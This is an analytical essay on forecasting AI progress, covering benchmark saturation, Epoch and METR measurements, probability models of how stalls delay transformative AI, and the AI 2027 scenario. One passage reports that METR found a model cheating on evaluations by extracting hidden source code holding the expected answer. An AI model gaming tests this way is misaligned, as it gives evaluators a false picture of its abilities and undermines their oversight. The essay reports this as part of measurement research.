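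On several tests, the best scores now have almost no room left to rise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the security test ExploitBench. These three scores will stay flat from now on, however good the next models are.

The ARC-AGI-3 score also depends heavily on the software around the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a proprietary set-up and 62.7% with the standard one. Someone who plotted Astra's higher score next to its successor's score on the standard set-up could mistake the change of software for a drop in ability. Progress can still be measured after models reach a full score, because later models could use fewer actions per level than Astra, which needed about half as many as human players.

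Saturation also makes it hard to compare models over long periods. Epoch found that before GPT-5 appeared, models had nearly maxed out most of the benchmarks on which GPT-3 had a meaningful score, so it could not use them to compare GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 directly.

Epoch's remedy is to keep adding harder tests to the index. In the two months to July 2026 it began tracking 22 more benchmarks. It had also launched MirrorCode, in which models rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56%, so scores can still rise a lot. But because Epoch estimates all the scores together, new data can change the scores of old models. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by 0.9 points between the two editions, equivalent to more than three weeks of progress. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which could hide a stall by raising scores without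 making models more useful.

### A stall test for the index

Epoch also publishes a 90% prediction interval for the score of the next model to set a record. If the trend continues, only about one in twenty record-setting models should score below the interval, so a score below it is a warning of a stall.

Such a warning can take months to arrive, as the summer of 2026 shows. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June, and no model in Epoch's data to mid-August beat it. A new model that barely beat it would still have fallen within the interval until mid-September, more than three months after Fable 5's release. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch scored at 167, slightly above trend, so the twelve-week pause meant very little.

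If progress had continued at half speed after Fable 5, new records would have taken about seven months to fall below the interval. If all progress stopped with Astra, a model that only just beat it would not fall below the interval until about late January 2027. The ECI can therefore confirm a long stall, but it is of little use for judging progress over the last quarter.

Public scores may also leave out unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz observes that the acceleration is visible when Anthropic's internal models are included, but that someone who looked only at its public models could argue for a single jump, at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Infobae reports that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure rose to 1.9 because it included newer unreleased models.

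### The limits of METR's tasks

Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, only a few results determine where METR's fitted curve crosses 50%.

The uncertainty was already large for horizons below 16 hours. METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes, with an interval from 109 to 1,225. The top of that interval is more than eleven times the bottom. That is about 3.5 doublings, or fourteen months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, in a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) warned against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous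 best.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans can also make progress appear to stall. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting these errors might lower the best models' 50% time horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. If the correction were applied to a new model but not to its predecessor, a 30% reduction would look like two months of lost progress, and a 60% reduction would look like more than five months.

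Models can also cheat on tests. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) concluded that the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a time horizon estimate, and explained that it has limited capacity and sometimes skips releases. A missing or unstable estimate in 2026 is therefore not evidence for or against a stall.

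METR has since added much longer tasks. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If these second-hand figures are right, the trend did not stall while METR lacked the tasks to measure it.

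The update also included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results show a weakness, but METR would have to repeat the tests to show a stall. The evaluation-design task has the opposite problem to a saturated benchmark, because models could get much better at designing evaluations and still score zero until they produced one that METR's staff wanted to use.

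### How long a stall must last to look permanent

Suppose a forecaster is sure that a stall has begun. For illustration, she assumes that 10% of stalls are permanent, meaning they outlast her forecast, and that the rest last nine months on average. She also assumes that the lengths of temporary stalls follow an exponential distribution, so a temporary stall has the same chance of ending in the next month however long it has already lasted.

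After t months, a temporary stall has a probability of e^(−t/9) of still being under way. A permanent one is certain to be. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the stall is permanent is therefore

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × e^(−t/9))

After six months this gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.513), or about 18%. As the table shows, the answer changes greatly if temporary stalls last three years on average. The table's last column is for a forecaster who considers the two averages equally likely.

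| Months since the stall began | Chance it is permanent if temporary stalls average 9 months | If they average 3 years | If either average is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 18% | 12% | 14% |
| 12 | 30% | 13% | 18% |
| 24 | 62% | 18% | 28% |
| 36 | 86% | 23% | 37% |

After two years of the same evidence, the forecaster in the first column thinks the stall is probably permanent, while the one in the second has hardly changed her mind. The last column stays closer to the second because a two-year stall also suggests that temporary stalls can be long. The result also depends on the share of stalls assumed to be permanent at the start. If temporary stalls last nine months on average, the probability that a stall is permanent after one year is 17% with a starting share of 5%, 30% with 10%, and 49% with 20%.

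The flat year after GPT-4 is a useful check on the first column. In February 2024, someone who treated it as a real stall would have put the chance that it was permanent at almost 30%. Progress took off a few months later. One case cannot refute a 30% probability, but it shows how easily a year without records can end.

A forecaster is rarely sure that a stall has begun. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that one is under way, and then the next record holder falls below Epoch's interval. If this happens 60% of the time during a stall and 5% of the time otherwise, the chance of a stall rises to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.045), or 57%. If 10% of stalls are permanent, the chance of a permanent one is only about 6%.

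She should also change her assumptions if she knows that the cause is a deliberate pause or a shortage of chips.

### Signs to look for

A real stall in capability should appear across several developers and several measures at once, including measures where scores are still well below the maximum. The companies that trailed OpenAI in 2023 kept improving until their models overtook GPT-4. If they had all stopped at about the same score, a technical limit would have been a much better explanation for the apparent stall. Companies' internal results would be even stronger evidence, especially if much larger training runs produced models no better than earlier ones.

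METR cautions against looking for a bend in the curve and estimating where it will level off. The early part of an S-curve looks like exponential growth, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. METR continued to fit an exponential because it had seen no evidence of slowing.

Newman's essay lists a broader set of signs for telling his fast scenario from his slow one, in which AI has no earth-shaking effect by 2035. He thought the most important sign was how much AI speeds up AI research, but doubted that outsiders could see it.

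| What to watch | Fast scenario | Slow scenario | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | Steady gains that hold up in use | Impressive scores but unreliable results | Steady gains on the ECI |
| Tasks without clear answers | Training methods extend to them | Gains stay confined to checkable tasks | METR found no useful evaluation designs |
| Long projects | Agents plan coherently for hours, and later for much longer | Tasks of more than a few hours remain hard | About a week on METR's tasks, far less on companies' own work |
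| Learning from experience | A breakthrough allows continuous learning | Models still depend on what they learned in training | Little sign of it in Epoch's tests |
| Spending on data centres | Keeps growing geometrically | Investors pull back for a time | Large planned increases for 2026 |
| AI's help with AI research | Gains compound | Researchers seeking breakthroughs work about twice as fast | Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before |

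He also listed better resistance to trickery, adoption beyond enthusiasts, a larger model that improves on many fronts at once, and at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models. He gave slow adoption little weight unless it held back AI development or showed that the systems were inflexible. If the fast scenario were right, he expected major progress on many of these signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

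The evidence doesn't fully match either scenario. Reasoning models and spending have followed the fast one. On learning from experience, however, Epoch found little evidence that models improved when they played a complex board game repeatedly. The doubled pace at Anthropic is compatible with both scenarios, since even Newman's slow one allows for AI to double researchers' speed. Whether the gain keeps growing would distinguish them. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

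The judgment tasks may give a clearer answer. If the horizon on checkable tasks keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold by November 2027. If METR's staff still can't find a useful AI-designed evaluation by then, it will be much harder to argue that progress on checkable tasks spreads to the rest of AI research.

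## How much a stall delays the forecast date

If AI progress stops for a year and then resumes where it left off, transformative AI arrives a year later than it otherwise would have. A forecaster doesn't know how many stalls there will be or how long they will last, but she can estimate the average delay and how far the actual delay might differ from it. The easiest mistake is to add time for stalls that her forecast already includes.

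### The expected delay

Suppose transformative AI needs T years of normal progress, which here means progress at the rate AI keeps up between stalls. Stalls begin at a rate of r per year of normal progress and last d years on average. On the way to the goal there will be rT stalls on average, with a total length of rTd years. The expected wait is therefore

T + rTd = T(1 + rd)

Suppose T is 6 years, with one stall for every three years of normal progress (r = 1/3) and stalls that last nine months on average (d = 0.75). The forecaster should expect two stalls, which together last 1.5 years, so the expected wait is 7.5 years.

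Engineers do the same calculation for machines that break down. *Lecture Notes 4AB00*, which covers the theory of manufacturing systems, divides the time a job takes on a working machine by the machine's availability, the fraction of time it works. In the example, AI makes progress for 3 years out of every 3.75, an availability of 80%, so 6 years of progress again takes 6/0.8 = 7.5 years.

The actual wait may be much shorter or longer. If stalls begin at random, the variance of the total delay is the expected number of stalls multiplied by the average of their squared lengths. For exponentially distributed lengths, that average is 2d², so the variance is 2rTd², or 2.25, and the standard deviation is 1.5 years. There is a 14% chance of no stall and a 10% chance that the wait exceeds 9.5 years. The median wait is 7.1 years, slightly less than the mean, because a few very long delays raise the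 mean.

All this assumes that a stall delays progress but doesn't undo it. *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over* (2007), a paper about computer jobs interrupted by failures, distinguishes jobs that resume where they stopped from jobs that must start over. If every stall sent AI back to today's level, the expected wait would be (1/r + d)(e^(rT) − 1), or about 24 years instead of 7.5.

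Such an extreme case is unlikely because researchers keep their models, code and published results. But a successor method may start out worse than the one it replaces. If each stall also erased six months of progress, AI would need 7.2 years of normal progress instead of six, since stalls can interrupt the repeated work too. The expected wait would be nine years.

Progress can also catch up after a stall. After the flat year that followed GPT-4, for example, METR's time horizon ended up only about three months behind schedule. In forecasting the arrival date, d should count only the time still lost after any catching up, which may be much shorter than the flat stretch on a graph. In the main example, if AI made up half the lost time after each stall, the expected wait would fall to 6.75 years.

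The forecaster can use the same model to revise her date when a stall happens. Suppose AI needs six more years of normal progress, so she expects to wait 7.5 years, allowing for stalls. If progress then stops for a year, AI still needs six years of normal progress and she still expects to wait 7.5 years, so her date moves back by a full year. After a year without a stall, AI would need five more years of normal progress and she would expect to wait 6.25 years, so her date would move three months earlier. These revisions balance in the long run because AI spends four times as long progressing as stalling. If she had made no allowance for stalls, her date would move back with every stall and never move earlier.

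A new stall may also change her estimate of r. If she had based it on two stalls in six years of normal progress, a third would raise r from 1/3 to 1/2 and the expected wait to 8.25 years. Her date would then move back by 1.75 years after a one-year stall. This revision is probably too large, because with only two or three stalls, one more could easily be chance.

### Counting stalls twice

Forecasters seldom know the rate of normal progress. They usually have only a fitted trend, which averages good and bad periods. If the data contain stalls like the ones in the example, extrapolating the trend gives 7.5 years without any adjustment. A forecaster who then multiplies by 1.25 to allow for stalls gets about 9.4 years, which is almost two years too long because it counts the stalls twice.

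The double counting is easy to miss with the time horizon. If the horizon doubled every 3.2 months between stalls, and stalls took up a fifth of the time, a fitted trend would show it doubling every four months. A forecaster couldn't tell from the four-month figure alone whether it included stalls, and would have to check the period it came from.

METR's seven-month doubling time covers 2019 to 2025, which includes the flat year after GPT-4. More recent estimates of about four months come mostly from models released after that year. Stalls cannot explain most of the difference. If the doubling time outside stalls had been four months throughout, stalls would have had to take up three of every seven months, or 43% of the period, to raise the average to seven months. The flat year was only about a sixth of the period, so progress outside stalls must have sped up as well.

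Forecasters therefore have more reason to allow for stalls when they extrapolate the four-month trend than when they extrapolate the seven-month one. At the rates in the example, two years of normal progress have a 51% chance of containing no stall. Forecasters who know that their data contain no stalls should apply the correction once, which lengthens a four-month doubling time to five months. They should be especially careful if they chose the recent period because progress was fast, since that choice makes their data less likely to include a typical number of stalls.

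If future stalls will probably be longer or more frequent than those in the data, the forecaster should make a further allowance by multiplying the wait that the trend predicts by the ratio of the new stall factor to the old one. For example, if stalls begin to last 18 months on average instead of nine, the factor 1 + rd rises from 1.25 to 1.5, a ratio of 1.2, and the wait rises from 7.5 years to nine. The allowance can also be negative. If stalls still average nine months but become half as frequent, the wait falls to 6.75 years.

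Future stalls may be worse than past ones because larger projects take longer to build and a successor method may have to wait for chips. A slowdown in compute growth, like the one Whitfill and colleagues modelled, would also slow normal progress, and the forecast would need a separate correction for that.

But other changes could bring the date closer. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with METR's time-horizon trend and allows it to slow down or speed up. The trend could slow down if compute, labour and other inputs grow more slowly. It could speed up if AI helps with research or if each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. A forecaster who adjusts only for the obstacles will predict a date that is too late, even if she estimates every obstacle correctly.

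Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, further adjusted its forecast to account for what it left out. With his settings, the model's median date for fully automated coding was late 2030, and he moved it to mid-2032. This lengthened the wait by about a third, counting from December 2025, when he published the forecast. His two main reasons were unknown limitations and mistakes in the model, and a possible shortage of data that it did not represent. Neither was simply a repeat of past stalls, so he was not obviously counting those stalls twice. He had made a similar adjustment to the team's previous model, which gave December 2028 for a comparable milestone, while his own median was 2030. By the end of 2025, he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

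His experience supports adding time when a model is new and little tested. It gives less support for adding time to a simple trend, which has fewer parts that can be wrong. Lifland made a smaller allowance for unknown errors in the newer model than in the older one because the team had tested the newer one more thoroughly.

### The same stall at different ranges

A one-year stall adds a year whether the goal is near or far, but it lengthens a short wait by a much larger proportion. If time horizons double every four months, going from 16 hours to one month (167 working hours) takes 13.5 months. A one-year stall extends that to 25.5 months, almost twice as long. If the goal is 20 years away, the same stall makes the wait 5% longer.

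Stalls still matter in long-range forecasts because there is time for many more of them. In the model, the expected delay is always 25% of the normal wait, but its predictability changes with the distance to the forecast date.

| Normal wait | Chance of no stall | Expected wait | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 months | 69% | 16.9 months | 7.8 months | 46% |
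| 6 years | 14% | 7.5 years | 1.5 years | 20% |
| 20 years | 0.1% | 25 years | 2.7 years | 11% |

The chance of at least one stall in 13.5 months is only 31%, so the median wait is still 13.5 months. The mean is more than three months longer because it includes the cases with stalls. At these rates, stalls don't change the median for any goal less than about 2.1 years of normal progress away. A forecaster can therefore reasonably ignore stalls when giving a median for such a goal, as long as her range of later dates is wide enough to allow for them.

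Over 20 years, some stalls are almost certain, but their lengths tend to average out. The uncertainty in the table comes only from the timing and length of stalls and treats r and d as known exactly. Errors in estimating r and d do not average out. If stalls last twice as long as the forecaster thinks, she will be about three months too early on average for the one-month horizon but five years too early for the distant goal. Her main risk is bad luck with a particular stall when forecasting over a short range, and wrong estimates of r and d when forecasting over a long one.

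This affects how much she can learn from a stall. If the one-month horizon arrives a year late, the delay is consistent with her original rates and one unlucky stall. If a goal she expected to take 25 years takes 35, the extra ten years are more than three and a half standard deviations, and she should suspect that her model was wrong.

### A small chance of a permanent plateau

So far every stall has ended. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance of a permanent plateau, in which case transformative AI never arrives. The mean arrival date is then undefined, because you can't average "never" with a number of years. Any mean the forecaster reports must leave out the plateau cases, and she should say so.

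The forecast still has a median, but it is later. She now gives only a 90% probability to futures in which transformative AI arrives, so the median of the whole forecast is the point by which it has arrived in 50/90, or 55.6%, of those futures. This is the 55.6th percentile of the remaining distribution. In the six-year example, the median moves from 7.1 years to 7.3, a delay of less than three months. Later percentiles move further.

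| Chance that transformative AI has arrived | Wait with temporary stalls only | Wait with a 10% chance of a plateau as well |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.1 years | 7.3 years |
| 80% | 8.6 years | 9.4 years |
| 85% | 9.0 years | 10.3 years |
| 90% | 9.5 years | No date |

The size of the shift depends on how spread out the remaining distribution is. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel of experts whether most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance. If it did happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by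 2065.

Those years all leave out the other 20%. Including it moves the experts' median to the 62.5th percentile of their conditional forecast (50/80 = 62.5%), which falls halfway between their 50% and 75% years, at about 2057. This figure is approximate because the institute took the median of each answer separately. Comparing the experts' 2050 with a forecaster's unconditional median makes the experts look about seven years more optimistic than they are. The 20% also includes cases in which AI keeps improving slowly and reaches the standard after 2100, so it is not an estimate of the chance that progress stops.

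A small chance of a plateau can matter more to the late tail of a forecast than many short stalls. An example in Lecture Notes 4AB00 shows why. Two machines each work 75% of the time, so a 15-minute job takes an average of 20 minutes on either. One rarely breaks down but takes about four hours to repair, while the other breaks down more often but takes 38 minutes to repair. The standard deviation of the job time is 50 minutes on the first machine and 20 minutes on the second.

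Suppose AI stalls begin only once in every 40 years of normal progress but last ten years on average. The expected wait is still 7.5 years, but there is an 86% chance of no stall, so the median wait is only six years, less than with frequent short stalls. The chance that the wait exceeds 15 years is about 6%, compared with 0.1% for the short stalls. A forecaster who knows only the average delay therefore knows very little about the chance of a very late date.

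A 1% chance of a permanent plateau, the extreme case, raises the chance of waiting more than 15 years from 0.1% to 1.1%, and a 10% chance raises it to about 10%. Making short stalls three times as frequent would raise the chance of a wait that long to only 6%, though it would lengthen the expected wait to 10.5 years. To justify a long tail, a forecaster therefore needs a reason why progress might stop for decades, rather than a list of ordinary setbacks.

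Lifland's forecast has such a tail. The adjustments that moved his median date for fully automated coding by about a year and a half also moved his 90th-percentile date from 2062 to 2085. His final 10th-percentile date was mid-2027, five years before the median, but his 90th-percentile date was more than 52 years after the median, a gap as long as 70 nine-month stalls.

Slower growth can produce the long tail much as a plateau does. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would make its forecast less uncertain. It replied that this would probably happen if the expected date came closer or stayed about the same, but that uncertainty might increase if the date moved later, partly because compute and the human workforce would be growing more slowly by then. A given shortfall in progress would then take more years to make up.

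The risk of a permanent plateau also grows with the distance to the goal. If 10% of stalls were permanent, as in the previous section's example, and a stall began once in every three years of normal progress, the chance of a permanent stall would be about 4% over 13.5 months, 18% over six years and 49% over 20 years. A forecaster who applies the same 10% plateau risk to every goal is assuming more risk than this for near goals, or less for distant ones.

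### Hofstadter's law

Hofstadter's law is a half-joking rule that things take longer than expected, even after allowing for the rule itself. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, illustrated it with computer chess in 1979. People who took it literally could never finish a forecast, because each allowance would require another. People who cite it disagree about how much time to add.

Cotra brought up the law in the 2023 dialogue by Habryka and colleagues. She found Kokotajlo's scenario sensible and gave it considerable weight, but she thought his timetable left little room for delay. Erdil said the same about Cotra's forecast. Kokotajlo then suggested that Erdil and Cotra seemed to correct for delay by multiplying the remaining time, whereas he would add something like three years. Erdil agreed that he would multiply, for AGI or anything else. He thought adding a fixed number of years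 was a poor method unless the forecaster had a strong reason specific to the field.

Kokotajlo's reason for adding was that he regarded the law as more or less the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a plan will take. He thought it applied when someone imagined a series of steps and estimated the time for each, but not when someone extrapolated a trend. He argued that nobody looks at decades of Moore's law and halves its slope because things take longer than expected.

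He multiplied the wait only for forecasts of early dates, because he thought these relied more on imagined steps and forecasts of later dates relied more on trends. In late 2023 he could easily imagine AGI in 2025, about two years away, so he doubled the wait to get 2027. He was willing to add a few more years but found it very implausible that he should add 15.

He also admitted making the mistake himself. He had expected at least one AI company to enthusiastically take the fastest route to AGI, but none had. He thought this would delay AGI by a few years, but did not think it was a reason to assume that AGI needed twice as many tenfold increases in compute.

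Computer chess offers some support for his distinction. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who were working on chess programs, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. It took 39 years for one to beat the world champion. Adding three years to their forecast, or even doubling it, would have left it far too short. Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolated the ratings of chess programs, predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000. Deep Blue did it in 1997, so he needed no allowance for delay. But people remember these two predictions partly because one was so wrong and the other so close.

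The stall model supports Erdil's view that the correction should multiply the normal wait, not add a fixed number of years. If stalls are equally likely at every point on the way to a goal, the expected delay is rd times the normal wait. At the rates used here, the delay is six months for a goal that needs two years of normal progress and five years for one that needs 20. Adding three years is right only for a goal that needs 12.

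However, Kokotajlo is right about when to apply the multiplier. If the trend already includes stalls, the multiplier should be one unless future stalls will be worse. Doubling the wait that a trend forecasts would be a very strong claim. If stalls took up 20% of the time in the data, they would have to take up 60% of the time in future for the wait to double, assuming the same rate of progress between stalls.

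A forecast can combine both kinds of reasoning, for example by giving half its weight to a plan that should take two years and half to a trend that implies 7.5 years. The average wait is then 4.75 years. Doubling only the plan's time raises the average to 5.75 years, doubling both times raises it to 9.5, and adding three years to both raises it to 7.75. In this example, the choice of correction matters much more than the exact length of a typical stall.

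A weakness in Kokotajlo's argument is that a trend does not show where transformative AI lies on it. The AI Futures Project extends METR's trend in its model, but has to guess which time horizon corresponds to fully automated coding. Forecasters may guess by imagining how AI would do the work, and overlook some of the steps just as they would in a plan. The planning fallacy can then affect their estimate of the required time horizon, even if the trend is perfectly straight.

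An error of this kind adds a fixed amount of time to the forecast, whether the original date was two years away or 20. If the horizon doubles every four months and the goal needs a horizon ten times longer than the forecaster thought, she has left out 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months. Adding three years implies that the goal needs nine more doublings, or a horizon 512 times longer than she thought. That error is large, but not absurd for someone who used a benchmark of tidy programming tasks to judge when AI could replace a whole staff. A single obstacle, such as a missing technique that takes three years to find, would also add the same amount of time to any forecast that depends on it.

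Neither form of the correction explains much of the disagreement among the three forecasters. Kokotajlo's median for automating 99% of remote jobs was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. If Kokotajlo's four years were all normal progress, stalls would have to take up 69% of the time to produce Cotra's median and 90% to produce Erdil's. Neither Cotra nor Erdil predicted anything like that. The three disagreed mainly about T, the amount of progress still needed, so a better estimate of how often AI progress stalls would not have resolved most of their disagreement.

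## What a most likely scenario should say about stalls

A forecaster can expect AI progress to stall and still write a most likely scenario without a stall, because the most likely course of events, the most likely date for transformative AI and the median date can all be different.

### Mode, median and mean

The mode of a forecast is the year in which transformative AI is most likely to arrive. The median is the year by which it is 50% likely to have arrived, and the mean is the average of the possible dates, weighted by their probabilities. Most AI forecasts have a long tail of late dates, which makes the median later than the mode and the mean later still.

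Toby Ord gives an example in *Broad Timelines* (2026). In early 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

Scenarios, like arrival dates, have a mode, but they have no natural median or mean. Nobody can average a scenario in which China invades Taiwan with one in which a new training method fails. A writer can order scenarios by arrival date and pick one that ends in the median year, but many will end in that year, each with its own setbacks.

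### A 20% risk of a stall in each of five years

Suppose transformative AI needs five years of normal progress, each of those years has an independent 20% chance of a stall, and each stall adds a year to the wait. The path with no stalls has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A path with one stall in a given year, such as year 3, has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 8%.

| Number of stalls | Possible paths | Chance of each path | Chance of this number of stalls | Years until arrival |
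|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 33% | 33% | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 8% | 41% | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 2% | 20% | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.5% | 5% | 8 |
| 4 or 5 | 6 | About 0.1% or less | 0.7% | 9 or 10 |

The path without a stall is at least four times as likely as any other. But the chance of at least one stall is 67%, and the most likely number of stalls is one, because five different paths contain exactly one. The most likely path therefore takes five years, while the mode, median and mean arrival times are all six years. A scenario should include one stall if it is meant to end on the most likely date, and none if it is meant to follow the most likely path.

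The comparison also depends on how finely the writer dates the stalls. If she names the quarter of each stall, and the risk is spread evenly over the year, each path with a single stall has only about a 2% probability. The path without a stall is then 16 times as likely as any other, although nothing about AI has changed. This comparison is unfair because she could divide up the path without a stall too, for example by which company is ahead in each quarter. A modal scenario is the most likely only among scenarios described at the same level of detail.

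Over a longer period, even the most likely path can be very unlikely. With the same 20% risk of a stall in each of 20 years, the path without a stall is still more likely than any other single path, but its probability is about 1%, and the most likely number of stalls is four. The stall-free path is the most likely one over any number of years as long as the risk in each year is below 50%, so its being the most likely is almost no evidence that progress will be smooth.

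The most likely number of stalls is less stable, because it depends on how well the forecaster knows the risk. Suppose she thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 5% or 35%. The average is still 20%, but the chance of no stall rises to 44% and the chance of exactly one falls to 26%. The most likely number is now zero, even though the chance of at least one is 56%.

### The case for leaving stalls out

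A scenario writer who includes a stall has to choose where to put it, and any particular choice is probably wrong. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns against building superintelligence, makes this argument about dramatic events in general. It calls AI 2027 "unrealistically smooth", since 30 months of real history would include wild turns, such as a major terrorist attack or a war between a superpower and its neighbour. Adding a couple of these would make the scenario more realistically weird but less likely to come true, because those particular events probably won't happen. On this view, a story in which people lose control of AI at the end of 2027 can be more likely than any other single story, even though the essay puts the median at about 2030 or 2031.

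Inventing a cause for the stall makes the story even less likely. If the stall in year 3 could have any of four equally likely causes and the writer blames a chip shortage, the probability of her path falls from 8% to 2%. Readers may still find the story more believable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The answers averaged 0.14%. Other forecasters, asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations, averaged 0.47%, although the combination cannot be more likely than a suspension for any reason.

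A scenario without delays can also be easier to check. A reader of *Broad Timelines* compared writing one to planning a project that should take six months, including setbacks, but whose written-out steps add up to only four. Although the six-month estimate is better for anyone whose own plans depend on the project, the four-month list is more useful to a colleague looking for mistakes.

In the 2023 dialogue by Habryka and colleagues, Kokotajlo described a scenario in six stages, beginning with a better model than GPT-4 in early 2024 and ending with superintelligence in the third quarter of 2026. The participants gave their chances of AGI by 2027 at the start and after each stage. If events reached the fourth stage, with AI agents reportedly doubling the productivity of AI researchers in late 2025, Kokotajlo's estimate would rise from 50% to 90%, Cotra's from 20% to 75% and Erdil's from 6%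 to 30%. Erdil's largest jump, to 95%, came at the fifth stage, in which AI did nearly all the research itself. The exercise showed exactly where they disagreed, and the dates made it easy to see later that events had fallen behind the scenario. Adding an invented stall in the middle would have made both the disagreement and the delay harder to see.

### Why a path without stalls arrives early

Stalls can only delay AI, so a scenario that leaves them out is both simpler and earlier than reality. In the five-year example, the most likely of the 32 paths is also the fastest. AI has a 67% chance of arriving later than in that scenario and no chance of arriving sooner. Another reader of *Broad Timelines* objected to the project comparison for this reason, arguing that if every improvement arrives without a roadblock, things have gone faster than expected rather than as expected.

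Cotra made a more general argument in the 2023 dialogue. She said that when the question is whether something will take four years or longer, uncertainty on almost any point makes the longer wait more likely, because there is little room for it to shorten the wait. Her uncertainties included how well models learn from a few examples, how they handle strange or hostile inputs, and how much work it takes to make them useful. If developers have an independent 80% chance of solving each of three such problems within four years, they have only a 51% chance of solving all three in that time.

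One of the others asked why this would apply to four years but not to 20. Cotra replied that it might apply to both, but that there are many more examples of big, difficult changes across a society over 20 years than over four. If developers had a 97% chance of solving each problem within 20 years, they would have a 91% chance of solving all three.

Her argument is strong against a forecast that assumes everything goes to plan, but weaker against a four-year median, which already gives a 50% chance to longer waits. Suppose the forecaster becomes less certain and decides that the wait is equally likely to be two years or eight. The median can stay at four years, but the average of those two waits is five.

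People usually reply to Cotra that AI progress can also speed up unexpectedly, especially if AI helps to improve itself. Cotra has since described an example. Around the time of the dialogue, she was funding new tests of AI agents and expected models to take two to three years to reach nearly full marks. About a year later, they seemed on course to do so in half that time.

AI 2027 has no major stall but includes a large acceleration. In the scenario, AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. The AI Futures Project explained that its story relied heavily on straight-line extrapolation until the end of 2026, after which it raised the trend lines to account for AI's help with research. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that self-improvement could fizzle out for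 lack of compute or "go vertical".

However, an acceleration saves less time than a slowdown by the same factor adds. During 2027 in the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task. The AI Futures Project thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At five times the speed, it would take about two and a half months, saving less than ten months. At a fifth of the speed, it would take five years, adding four years. Even if accelerations and slowdowns are equally common, the slowdowns will move the mean date more. Cotra's asymmetry therefore holds for the mean and the late tail of a forecast, but it holds for the median only if the forecaster started from an optimistic plan.

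### AI 2027 and its readers

Before AI 2027 appeared in April 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 because of new modelling and evidence, though 2027 remained the single year he thought most likely. A footnote recorded the change. The team considered moving the story back by a year, but thought this would take a lot of work without changing its implications much.

A co-author defended the choice in the comments on *Broad Timelines*. The scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, because giving one person the final say seemed better than design by committee. The co-author considered it fine to build a scenario around the mode if it falls roughly between the forecaster's 15th and 85th percentiles and the team is open about this. By that rule, a stall-free scenario is acceptable in the five-year example, where progress has a 33% chance of going that fast. At the same yearly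 risk of a stall, the chance falls below 15% once the scenario needs nine years of progress.

Team members placed the same scenario at different points in their own forecasts. One co-author put it at around his 20th percentile, with a median in the early 2030s. Alexander also recalls saying at the time that there was only about a 20% chance of events moving as fast as the scenario. In the comments on the forum version of *Thoughts on AI 2027*, someone linked to the project gave a median in the second half of 2028 but said the scenario's capabilities progress was close to his modal timeline.

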